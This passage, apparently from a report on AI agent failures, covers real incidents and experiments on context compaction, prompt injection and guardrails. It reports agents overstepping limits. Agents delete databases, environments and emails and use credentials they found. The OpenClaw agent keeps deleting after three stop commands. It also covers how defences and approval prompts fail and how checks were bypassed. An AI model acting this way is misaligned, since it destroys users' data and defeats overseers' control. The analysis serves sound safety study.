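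Fortune (2026) traced the deletion to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop. That mistake produced the duplicates, but by Grigorev's account, the command targeted the live platform because the old file was back in place. Inexperience doesn't explain the deletion either, since Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* notes that Grigorev knows Terraform well enough to include it in his courses.

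Huang's distinction fits this case. Grigorev had authorised a task (removing the duplicates) and allowed an operation (running the command), but he never agreed to the outcome. Another approval request would have helped only if it had listed what the command would destroy.

The automatic backups disappeared with the database, as seemed to happen at PocketOS. AWS support found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Both companies were lucky to recover their data, since neither had arranged or tested the means of recovery.

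### Kiro and Amazon's reply

In December 2025, AWS had an outage that involved its own coding agent, Kiro. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report that engineers had allowed Kiro to make some changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Four people familiar with the matter said the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval.

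Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Only one service failed, a tool that shows customers what they spend on AWS, and only in one of AWS's 39 regions. The engineer had broader permissions than expected, and Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The company also told the newspaper that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting.

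Several Amazon employees linked a second outage to another of the company's AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". It had earlier made the narrower claim that the second incident didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service. The two statements could both be true if the incident was internal and outside AWS.

Amazon's explanation of the December outage is incomplete. The access settings explain why the deletion was possible, but not why it was chosen, and Amazon didn't address Kiro's reported choice in its public reply. An engineer could have made the same choice by hand. To find out whether Kiro made it more likely, Amazon would have to compare people and agents on similar tasks with the same permissions. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures.

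Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. A second reviewer can catch a person's mistake as well as an agent's, so the requirement is consistent with both user error and agent error, although The Decoder suggests that it fits poorly with the claim of user error.

### Are these ordinary permission errors?

Mondaq's *The AI Didn't Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There* makes a more general version of Amazon's argument, that the fault lies in poor access control and the agent is incidental. In the PocketOS case, it argues, the token had far more permissions than its purpose required, and the same set-up would have been dangerous in the hands of any employee or contractor. (The article wrongly calls the deletion request unauthenticated. Railway's system accepted the request because the token authenticated it.) The Daily WTF also criticized PocketOS for keeping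 such a powerful token where the agent could find it.

This view has a lot of merit. Excessive permissions and untested backups caused losses long before LLM agents existed, and engineers already know how to fix both. Blaming the model can also distract a company from what it controls, such as the token that PocketOS could have removed even though it couldn't retrain Claude.

Agents find and use permissions that a person would leave alone. A contractor who hit a credential problem in staging would probably ask a colleague for the right credential. She would be unlikely to search unrelated files for another one, and even less likely to use it to delete a volume. Many companies have relied on this restraint without realising it, because a permission that nobody uses causes no trouble. Abdelwahab adds that a person knows why she is running a command, whereas an agent works from an interpretation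 of its task that can drift.

Experiments support part of this reply. An OpenAI agent got into health portals run by the Australian government, which began an inquiry in September 2026. Wang and colleagues recreated the incident using a browser with a saved sign-in. Agents used the sign-in to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, and entered it in none of the 30 control sessions. Current models will therefore readily use a credential they happen to find. But nobody put people through the same test, and people also borrow passwords and take shortcuts, so the size of the difference between agents and people is unknown.

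Even a modest difference in how often people and agents misuse access would matter. Suppose a person would misuse a stray token once in 10,000 tasks and an agent once in 500. The agent is then 20 times as likely to misuse it on any given task, and the total risk also depends on how many tasks each completes. The exposure is probably growing, since Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), based on millions of interactions, found that Claude Code is working on its own for longer.

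The permission error and the agent's conduct both contribute. The sceptics are right that the first repair is to remove the excessive permission, because this protects against careless people, careless agents and thieves. Their conclusion that the agent made no difference is less convincing. A company takes a larger risk when it gives an agent the same access as its staff than it took when it gave that access to the staff.

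### Limiting the damage whatever the model does

Several remedies work even if the model ignores every instruction. The ones covered here reduce what an action can affect or make it possible to undo. Approval prompts and enforced spending limits can also stop a harmful action.

**Separate credentials.** An agent should have its own account with only the permissions it needs. Wang and colleagues also advise builders to keep production credentials out of its reach, which means storing them where its commands can't read them. This mostly takes staff time, because someone has to work out what each task needs, replace old keys, and help when the agent lacks a permission for legitimate work. The service also has to offer narrow enough permissions, which Railway may not have done for PocketOS.

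Railway now points its customers to a connector for agents that keeps no tokens on disk and lets the user choose which projects an agent can reach. An agent could still bypass the connector if it found an old token, which is how the PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's safer routes. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in claiming that the connector's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

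**Staging.** A separate copy of the system lets an agent make mistakes without touching live data. PocketOS had one, but the token also worked in production, so each system needs its own credentials. A copy requires a second set of servers and must be kept similar to the live system, since tests on an outdated copy can miss problems. A separate set-up would have cost Grigorev about $5 to $10 a month. After the deletion, he paid about 10% more for AWS to get faster support.

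**Delayed deletion.** Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, including those made through its API. It also delays the deletion of backups. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so the delay would almost certainly have saved his database. It would help less with an archive that nobody opens for months. The provider has to store unwanted data for two more days, and customers who need to erase personal information quickly have to wait. The shop could likewise hold each refund for an hour before paying it, but this would slow refunds for everyone.

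A backup is independent if the action or account that destroys the original can't destroy the copy. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian fund with $124 billion, though no AI agent was involved. Google's copies in other regions didn't prevent the loss, but a backup with another company did, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024).

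Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, an automatic process restores the latest one to a new database and runs a simple query to check that it works. It then stops the database, so he pays for storage but not for computing. Such backups take time to set up, and each copy of customer data must also be protected. They also miss any data added since the last backup. A nightly backup at 2 am would have been 21 hours old when the agent destroyed his database at about 11 pm.

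**Fixed scripts.** Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC told IT Brew that companies should use ordinary scripts for critical tasks such as deleting dormant accounts. A script runs known steps with specified credentials, and can save an "undo file" that describes the original state. The agent can then decide when to run the script but can't change what it does, provided the agent has no other access to the same accounts. But someone has to write and maintain a script for each task, and the agent can't adapt it to a case the writer didn't foresee.

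Backups and undo files can't bring back money that has left the company. The shop could instead pay refunds from a separate account that never holds more than £2,000. The mistaken £4,000 refund would then fail, but a £15 refund mistakenly issued as £1,500 would still go through. Staff would have to top up the account by hand, and on a busy day some customers would have to wait for their money.

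## Missing context

A customer phones the household-goods shop about a cracked kettle, and a member of staff refunds her £40. The money takes a few days to arrive, so she also writes to the refund agent, which pays her another £40. The shop's instructions were clear and the payment was within the agent's permissions, but the agent didn't take the phone call into account.

This fault is missing context. A fact that would have changed the action existed, but the model either didn't have it or didn't use it. The fact can be about the world, such as an earlier refund, or about what the user has said, such as a rule. (If the shop had never decided what to do about second claims, the objective would be vague instead.)

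### Five ways to miss one refund

| Form | How the agent misses the phone refund | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Never supplied | The colleague pays by bank transfer and notes it only on paper | Record such refunds where the agent can read them |
| Available but not looked up | The refund is in the payment records, but the agent doesn't search them | Have the harness check the records before every refund |
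| Lost in compaction | The agent reads about the refund early in a long chat, and a later summary omits it | Store such facts outside the summary |
| Present but overlooked | The refund is in the context, deep in a long order history, but the model requests a payment anyway | Shorten the context, or show the refund status at the moment of payment |
| Out of date | The agent looks up the order at 10:00, the colleague refunds it at 10:05, and the agent pays at 10:10 | Check again immediately before paying |

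Each version costs the shop £40, and the agent's reply to the customer could be the same in all of them. To tell the versions apart, an investigator has to compare the model's context when it requested the payment with the shop's records at that moment.

Bi and colleagues make part of this distinction in their list of agent failures. They use "insufficient context" when the model's input lacked essential information and "context miss" when the model overlooked information it had. The paper note and the bad summary would get the same label, although one requires a change in the shop's routine and the other a change in the harness.

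A check in code just before payment would catch every version except the paper note. But the builder has to know in advance which fact to check, and in longer, more varied work, many of the facts that matter are hard to predict.

### How a context fills up

Developers measure context in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Claude Opus 4.6 accepts about a million tokens and GPT-5.3-Codex 400,000. A long programming task can use several hundred thousand, mostly because every file the agent reads and every command it runs adds text.

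The harness compacts the context when

$$\ell(H) \ge \alpha L$$

where $\ell(H)$ is the length of the history so far, $L$ is the model's limit, and $\alpha$ is a fraction that the builder sets, usually 0.90 to 0.95. With a limit of 400,000 and $\alpha = 0.9$, compaction starts at 360,000 tokens. Most harnesses then ask the model to summarise its work, discard the history and continue from the summary. Some also clear old tool results and leave a placeholder.

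In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested what these summaries lose. They ran several models in one coding harness on tasks that take hours, such as rebuilding a program from its documentation. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scores were similar whether compaction started at 160,000 tokens or 380,000. An agent can lose most of its history and still do well because its unfinished work is saved in files it can reread.

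Summaries of an agent's earlier work can omit the rules it was given. In a program-rebuilding task, there were three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of these rules, the tenth 1.93, and the thirtieth 2.65, although the harness's instructions explicitly called for lasting constraints. Once a summary omits a rule, later summaries have nothing to copy it from.

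About 36% of the rules survived ten compactions, compared with the 3% or so that would have survived if every summary had lost rules at the same rate as the first. Differences between models probably explain much of this gap. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 of the three rules per compaction and never dropped all three, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 and lost all three in 80% of its compactions.

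Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had stated 269 constraints. The summaries that followed kept 81% of them. They lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers' explanation is that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the prohibitions.

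These losses don't prove that compaction causes misconduct. In the program-rebuilding runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so rules lost in compaction can't explain how it started. The best-known case in which a lost rule seems to have mattered involved an email inbox.

### The OpenClaw inbox

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, working to keep AI systems doing what people intend. In February 2026, she was using OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that had sorted a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. She then pointed it at her real inbox and asked what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to her post as quoted by Willison (2026).

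The agent began deleting emails in bulk. One of its commands included a comment describing a "nuclear option" for everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue, who was watching from her phone, asked the agent what it was doing and then told it three times to stop, but it kept running commands. She ran to the Mac mini and ended the processes by hand.

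Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which "lost my original instruction". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she called it a "rookie mistake". The agent apologised and said it had saved a rule to get approval first.

Accounts differ on how many emails the agent deleted. The ROGUE-AI catalogue by Wang and colleagues puts the number at more than 200, and Windows Central reports hundreds. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent deleted her "entire inbox", which doesn't fit a command that spared recent mail and a keep list. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only that the agent attempted to delete emails.

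Compaction can explain why the agent no longer had the rule, but not why it kept deleting after Yue told it to stop, since she sent those messages after the deletions had begun. The harness may have held her messages back until the model finished its current work, in which case they were never in the context. Or the model may have received them and carried on. Her screenshots don't show which fault occurred.

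The lost prohibition also doesn't fully explain why a request for suggestions led to a mass deletion. Another user suggested that OpenClaw's instruction files had told it to be proactive. Yue replied that she had already removed every such line she could find but might have missed one, and that she hadn't figured this part out. Huang points out that Yue's instruction was perfectly clear, but the software didn't treat it as something to preserve.

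### Testing whether the lost rule matters

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an imitation of Yue's inbox. An agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b had to suggest deletions and wait for approval. After its context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it. The agent then received a scripted prompt to go on, such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion.

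In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary, but it deleted emails in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary omitted the user's rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). When the summary kept the rule, the agent deleted emails in 2 of 25 sessions (8%). When the user repeated the rule immediately after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the rule therefore made deletions much more likely, but having it didn't reliably prevent them.

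In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether models still follow a rule after their context is compacted. Chen gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to break it. No model broke the rule when the full history was in its context. After compaction, the models broke it in 30% of sessions, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

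GLM-5.1 did well because it wrote good summaries. It broke the rule in 60% of sessions when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and in none when he put the rule back. So whether an agent follows a rule can depend more on which model writes the summary than on which model acts on it.

Compaction raised the violation rate for company-specific rules by 50 percentage points, but by only 6 for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Training already makes models likely to refuse to disclose that number, but a company's rule against purchases above $100 exists only in the context.

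Chen deliberately kept his summaries short, which exaggerates the problem. When he varied the limit, violations rose from 7% with 300 words to 28% with 15 words. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that summaries kept only 17% of rules on average, compared with 81% in real coding sessions. However, they mostly tested smaller models and built many of their histories by joining separate conversations, so a rule stated at the start had little to do with what followed. Real losses are probably closer to the 19% in coding sessions, but losing one rule in five is still serious when the rule protects someone's email.

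Rules are fairly easy to protect. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which many harnesses do not summarize. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any rules into a separate list and attach the list to every summary. The list kept more than 90% of the rules, and models then complied on 93% to 96% of test questions. Such a list also has to drop any rule the user withdraws.

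### Facts that the model has but doesn't use

A bigger context limit postpones compaction, but a model may not use everything in a long context, and much depends on the task. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens and separated recall from state tracking. Recall means finding a fact in the text. State tracking means working out a current value from a series of changes, as when someone follows a ball under cups that keep swapping places.

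The leading models had near-perfect recall even at 512,000 tokens, but on several state-tracking tasks they often did no better than a naive strategy. Some models lost up to 80% of their short-context performance by 128,000 tokens.

The refund agent should therefore have little trouble finding the words "refunded by phone" in a long chat. It is more likely to go wrong when it has to work out what the shop still owes after a part refund, a cancelled payment and a replacement kettle. Yen and colleagues told the models not to solve these tasks with code, so an agent that can query a database may do much better. The weakness therefore matters most for facts that exist only in the conversation.

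Agents can also retrieve the right fact and then not act on it. In the harder tests of *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the agent retrieved the correct, latest value from its memory in 55 episodes but acted on it in only 30 of them. A builder who checked only retrieval would have counted all 55 as successes. These results come from a small pilot.

Older models had more trouble with length alone. In *CorpusQA* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, fell from 80 points at 128,000 tokens to 51 at a million. Newer models have improved more on easy tasks than on hard ones. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several basic tasks at 128,000 tokens, but their results dropped sharply as the tasks became harder. *ATLAS* (2026) found that performance declined fairly steadily up to 128,000 tokens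 across 26 models, and that beyond that length some models performed far better than others. A developer's advertised limit is therefore a poor guide to how much text a particular model can use.

The information an agent has can also be out of date. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe a database agent that kept writing queries for an old table layout after somebody had renamed the columns. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 400 scenarios in which new information makes an earlier memory invalid. Models often accepted outdated assumptions in questions and struggled to recognize that one change in a person's life made other memories wrong too.

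Approval steps can make outdated information a bigger problem. If a £140 refund waits three hours for a member of staff to approve it, the lookup it was based on is three hours old when the refund is paid. The harness should therefore repeat the lookup after the approval.

### Adding the missing fact

If an agent does harm because it lacks a fact, giving it the fact should prevent the harm. Wang and colleagues tested this in their ROGUE-AI rebuilds of reported incidents. For each of five models, they selected the rebuilds in which the model had caused harm in at least two of three sessions, which gave them 7 to 11 rebuilds per model. They then changed one element at a time and ran the sessions again.

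The main change was to follow each tool result with a note that named the hazard and its consequence. Some sessions instead had a note of equal length that didn't mention the hazard, because any extra text might change a model's behavior.

| Change | Sessions with harm, range over five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| Note that doesn't mention the hazard | 83–98% |
| Note with the fact only | 58–82% |
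| Note with the fact and its consequence | 3–62% |
| Rule restated in the user's message | 67–80% |
| Safe method available but not mentioned | 67–100% |
| Safe method named in the task | 17–60% |

(The last three changes applied only to rebuilds that had a rule or a safe method.)

The full warning reduced harm for every model, most clearly for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Restating the rule helped much less. That makes sense if the agent doesn't connect the rule with what it is about to do. An agent that runs tests to check its own repair may not treat running them as changing the production database, however often the user forbids changes.

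The results for safe methods show that agents often fail to look for them. For example, when a project included a command that runs the tests on a temporary database, the agents mostly used the ordinary command unless the task named the safer one.

Wang and colleagues made single edits while replaying 208 harmful sessions, and the results show how the models differ. The rows below overlap because the harm in a session could have several causes.

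| Finding | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.6-sol | Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 | DeepSeek-V4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 34 | 42 | 34 | 49 | 49 | 208 |
| At least one edit removed the harm | 25 | 26 | 29 | 27 | 11 | 118 |
| Removing the request for the step, or the pressure, worked | 15 | 17 | 15 | 8 | 8 | 63 |
| A warning worked whether early or late | 16 | 7 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 53 |
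| Only an early warning worked | 0 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| Only a late warning worked | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Restating the rule worked | 5 | 5 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 32 |
| The model repeated the harm despite a late warning, and no edit worked | 0 | 3 | 2 | 15 | 22 | 42 |

An early warning appeared in the first tool result and a late one in the last result before the harmful step. In 19 sessions only the early warning worked, which suggests that some models settle on a plan and then don't revise it. A correct fact can reach those models too late to change what they do, even if it arrives before the damage happens.

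### Missing knowledge or missing care

Missing knowledge is the better explanation when a model stops doing harm once it has the relevant information. If it continues despite having that information, including the consequence, the problem is closer to a lack of care. "Care" here refers only to whether a warning changes the model's choice, not to anything the model feels.

By this standard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6-luna failed mostly because of missing information. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed mostly because of disregard for the harm, since it repeated the harm despite a late warning in 22 of 49 sessions, and no session showed the pattern in which a warning works at either point. Gemini 3.5 Flash had 15 sessions that pointed to missing information and 15 that pointed to disregard. Better documentation would therefore help some models a good deal, but a builder using DeepSeek-V4-Flash would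 have to rely more on limits in code.

The test for single sessions is strict, so it may overstate the lack of care. An edit counted only if the confidence intervals for the two harm rates didn't overlap. With five attempts per condition, that required harm in all five without the edit and in none with it. A warning that prevented harm in three of five attempts would not have counted.

The fact alone had only a weak effect, which suggests that the agent failed to work out what the fact implied, rather than that it lacked knowledge or didn't care. People make the same mistake, which is why a good warning label states the consequence as well as the ingredient.

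The warning is limited as a remedy because Wang and colleagues had built the trap and already knew what would go wrong. A company that knew its tests would drop the live database would change the tests instead of adding a warning. Warnings are more useful for hazards that come with a tool and affect many customers. For example, Railway could have its deletion tool warn that deleting a volume also deletes the backups, though the warning would have to reach the agent before the deletion.

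### Prompt injection, the reverse fault

In prompt injection, text from a web page, email or file enters the context, and the model wrongly treats it as an instruction. This differs from missing context, where the agent lacks or overlooks something that should have affected its action. If a customer attaches a document that tells the refund agent to pay her £90, the agent should treat it as a claim to check, not an order from the shop.

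Both faults arise because the shop's rules, the customer's message and the attached document all reach the model as text in one context. Labels mark where each piece came from, but the model still has to give each the right weight.

Current models resist prompt injection better than older ones. Wang and colleagues rebuilt twelve published injections against real products, and the five models they tested caused harm in 2 of 180 sessions. On GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, five of the eight injections that the team retried worked. Across all the rebuilds in which the agent could follow untrusted text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in none of its 138 sessions and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 28%.

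All five models did more harm in rebuilds with no attacker than in rebuilds of prompt injection, so a model's resistance to hostile instructions gives little assurance about how it will handle ordinary hazards. Injection still isn't a minor risk, because an attacker can keep changing the text until something works, while a shared database stays as it is.

Text can mislead an agent even when nobody intended harm. In 21 of the 208 harmful sessions, removing text written by an innocent third party eliminated the harm. The summary after a compaction can also mislead the agent. In one session of the rebuilt inbox, the summary omitted the rule and changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails, and the agent then followed the summary.

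### Should the agent get everything?

The shop could load every order, email and staff note into the refund agent's context, which models with million-token limits make possible for a small business. Doing so would prevent most cases in which nobody supplied a fact or the agent didn't look it up.

Putting more information in the context would turn some missing-context failures into cases where the model overlooks a fact it was given. *LOCA-bench* (2026) gives agents the same kind of work in increasingly large environments. Most models exceeded 70% accuracy at 8,000 tokens, and the gaps between them widened from about 32,000. *FronTalk* (2026) found that cutting the context of Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, could improve its work in long conversations, even with a limit of 10,000 tokens. A full context also triggers compaction sooner, and it costs more because the harness resends it on every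 pass. With 200,000 tokens of shop records in the context, the model would process more than 800,000 tokens to issue a £40 refund in four passes.

For a shop, privacy is a stronger objection to giving an agent every customer's orders, because anything in the context can end up in a reply. The agent can put one customer's address in an email to another, which it can't do if it holds only order 1182. The customer who placed that order also has no reason to want her details in thousands of other people's chats.

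More material also means more text from strangers. If each document has a probability $h$ of containing a hostile instruction, and the documents are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ documents does is

$$1 - (1 - h)^n$$

If the chance $h$ that a document contains such an instruction is one in a thousand, an agent that reads 5 documents has a 0.5% chance of encountering one, and an agent that reads 1,000 has a 63% chance. This value of $h$ is invented, but the risk rises with every document for any $h$ between 0 and 1.

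The shop would do better to give the agent a few chosen facts for each action. Before a refund, the harness can fetch the order, all payments already made on it and the current returns policy, and place them at the end of the context, next to the request. The shop's standing rules belong in the system message, where compaction doesn't alter them. The agent can search for anything else it needs with a tool that returns only this customer's records. It still won't know about the refund that somebody recorded only on paper.

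## What guardrails can and cannot stop

The refund agent can have every relevant fact in its context and still request a payment the shop doesn't want. A guardrail is meant to stop that payment, and how reliable it is depends on what enforces it.

### Six kinds of guardrail

| Guardrail | Example in the refund agent | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | The standing instructions forbid refunds above £100 | The model follows the rule |
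| Trained refusal | The model won't help a customer who admits that her claim is false | The developer's training covers the case |
| Classifier | A second model reads each refund request and blocks any that look wrong | The second model judges correctly |
| Human confirmation | A member of staff approves or rejects the refund | The person notices the problem |
| Limit in code | The harness rejects any refund above £100 | The builder sets the right limit and sends every payment through it |
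| Isolation | The agent works on a copy of the order records, with no connection to the payment company | Nobody leaves a connection open |

Prompt rules and trained refusals work only by shaping the model's output, so neither can stop a forbidden payment once the model has requested it. A classifier or a person can still block the request, but either can misjudge it. Coded limits and isolation don't depend on anyone's judgement at that moment. The model can't exceed a coded limit just by requesting it, because the harness controls which requests run.

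Many products combine several kinds of guardrails. Human confirmation, for example, needs code that holds the request until the person answers. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* distinguishes the sandbox from the approval policy, which determines when the coding agent has to ask for permission. The sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits where the agent can write and whether it can reach the network.

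### The £4,000 refund under a rule and under a limit

In the earlier example of a mistaken unit, the refund tool expects pounds, but the model gives the amount in pence and writes "4000" for a £40 kettle. Suppose the shop's only guardrail is a sentence in the prompt, "never refund more than £100". The model treats 4000 as £40, which is under the limit, so it issues the refund and the customer receives £4,000. Emphasising the rule wouldn't help, because the model is already applying it to the wrong amount.

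With a coded limit, the harness compares 4000 with 100 and holds the request for a member of staff. It does this whether the 4000 resulted from a misread order, a persuasive customer or the loss of a rule during compaction.

The limit still misses smaller versions of the mistake. If the shop owes a customer 60p for delivery and the model writes "60", a £60 refund goes through. A second limit that compares the refund with what the customer paid would catch this. Code enforces only the limits the builder chose, so the builder has to think of the second limit before it is needed.

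### Agents that break stated rules

Prompt rules often work. When Wang and colleagues ran their rebuild of the Replit incident in two commercial coding agents, both agents asked for permission because of the code freeze. In their eight rebuilds of incidents where an agent had broken an explicit rule, the two GPT-5.6 models caused no harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 23% of sessions, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 30%. A company that switches models may therefore get less protection from the same rule. Techzine observed that the safety rules in the prompts at PocketOS didn't work as enforceable controls.

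Agents seem especially likely to break a rule when they can't finish their task without doing so. To recreate the first step of the Hugging Face incident, Wang and colleagues ran groups of agents in separate containers. Half the agents couldn't finish because another agent had received their decryption key by mistake. A configuration file listed a shared message board that nobody had told the agents to use. In one run, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for it. When the file listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 agents in the run posted.

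The team then added a rule against messaging other workers, and 39 of the 50 agents without a key still posted. The higher share doesn't mean the rule backfired, because this run also included a sentence about scoring that may have added pressure. But the rule clearly failed to keep agents off the board, while a different line in the configuration file kept them off. Wang and colleagues advise builders to leave shared services out of such environments.

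*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared a written rule with an enforced one more directly. It tested coding agents with and without a 278-word rules file of the kind programmers put in a project, and with and without a gate that blocked forbidden requests to a mock service. The agents' own permission prompts were off. In 90 steps behind the gate, agents tried to cross a boundary five times, three times without the file and twice with it, and the gate blocked every attempt. In seven of the 45 runs without the gate, forbidden requests reached the service, although the service itself refused three of them.

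Five attempts are too few to establish whether the rules file changed the agents' behaviour. Because of an error in his script, Dhuri also never tested the file at these boundaries without the gate. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the gate works than that the rules file doesn't work.

The file did have one clear effect that Dhuri hadn't planned. On these tasks, a rule to protect against duplicate requests conflicted with a rule to do exactly what the task asked. Three agents did exactly what the task asked. OpenAI's Codex CLI added the protection, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Dhuri had written the tests to favour the task, so the drop partly reflects how he would have settled the conflict. An agent that appears to disregard one rule may be following another, and the person who wrote both may not have noticed that they conflict.

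### Defences in the rebuilt incidents

Wang and colleagues also tested defences, mostly ones suggested by the incident reports or the vendors' fixes. For some defences, they then adapted the incident to get past them. The table gives total results across their five models.

| Defence | Sessions with harm | With the incident adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, labels or a monitoring model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
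| Checks on the tool call, such as lists of allowed actions, spending caps and narrow credentials | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

The rows cover different incidents, so they aren't a strict ranking. Each model also had only 27 sessions with confirmation. By the formula Wang and colleagues use, a model that caused no harm in 27 sessions could still have a true harm rate of up to about 12%.

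Checks on the tool call worked well until the incident changed. Wang and colleagues explain that these checks matched the form of an action, but the same harm can take more than one form. A list of forbidden actions covers only what its writer thought of. Even rules that code enforces perfectly have this weakness, because the code has to describe the harm in terms a computer can test.

Data-flow tracking labels each piece of data with its origin and blocks transfers that the label doesn't allow. In the refund agent, it could stop one customer's address from appearing in an email to another, however the model worded the email. It probably wouldn't have protected Replit's database, because deleting records doesn't send data anywhere.

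Prompt injection filters have a similar gap. They look for planted instructions, but most harmful incidents in actual use had no attacker, so a filter had nothing to find. In rebuilds of incidents, GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 7% of sessions where untrusted instructions were involved and in 32% where the problem was authority that nobody had limited.

### What people do with approval prompts

The simulated user approved only what the task had asked for, however many prompts it received, but real users approve almost everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding tool accept 93% of permission prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

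Careful reviewers can have a high approval rate too. If 999 of every 1,000 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than individual requests. But a plan also gives people more to disagree with, including matters of taste.

In one experiment, 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment, and a research company replaced the text of one permission prompt for each tester with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

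Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making the classifier the default. The testers also had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs, so they may have read less carefully than someone working on her own company's database. Low stakes are less likely to explain the decline over a session, since the stakes were low throughout, but testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

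Smaller studies have found similar results. In *Options, Not Clicks*, a 2026 study of consent prompts, 3 of 16 participants read the prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making clear how it would affect the files (some reports fit both descriptions).

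Fatigue can also lead users to turn off permission prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that a sizeable minority of users had permanently allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A product that treats each approval as evidence of trust, and shows fewer prompts as a result, could be relying on clicks from people who had stopped reading the prompts.

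### Approved steps and an unapproved result

Even an attentive person can approve a harmful action if the approval prompt shows only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called "report.csv", then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, but sending the file breaks the user's rule.

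Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them harmful. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original rule and a log of all steps in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
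| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly helped, but the extra benefit of arranging it around the combined effect is uncertain. After adjustment, that arrangement reduced harmful approvals by an estimated 8 percentage points or so, with a 95% interval from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. When the violation arose from a dependency across several steps, the last two prompts did equally badly, with 7 harmful approvals out of 30 each.

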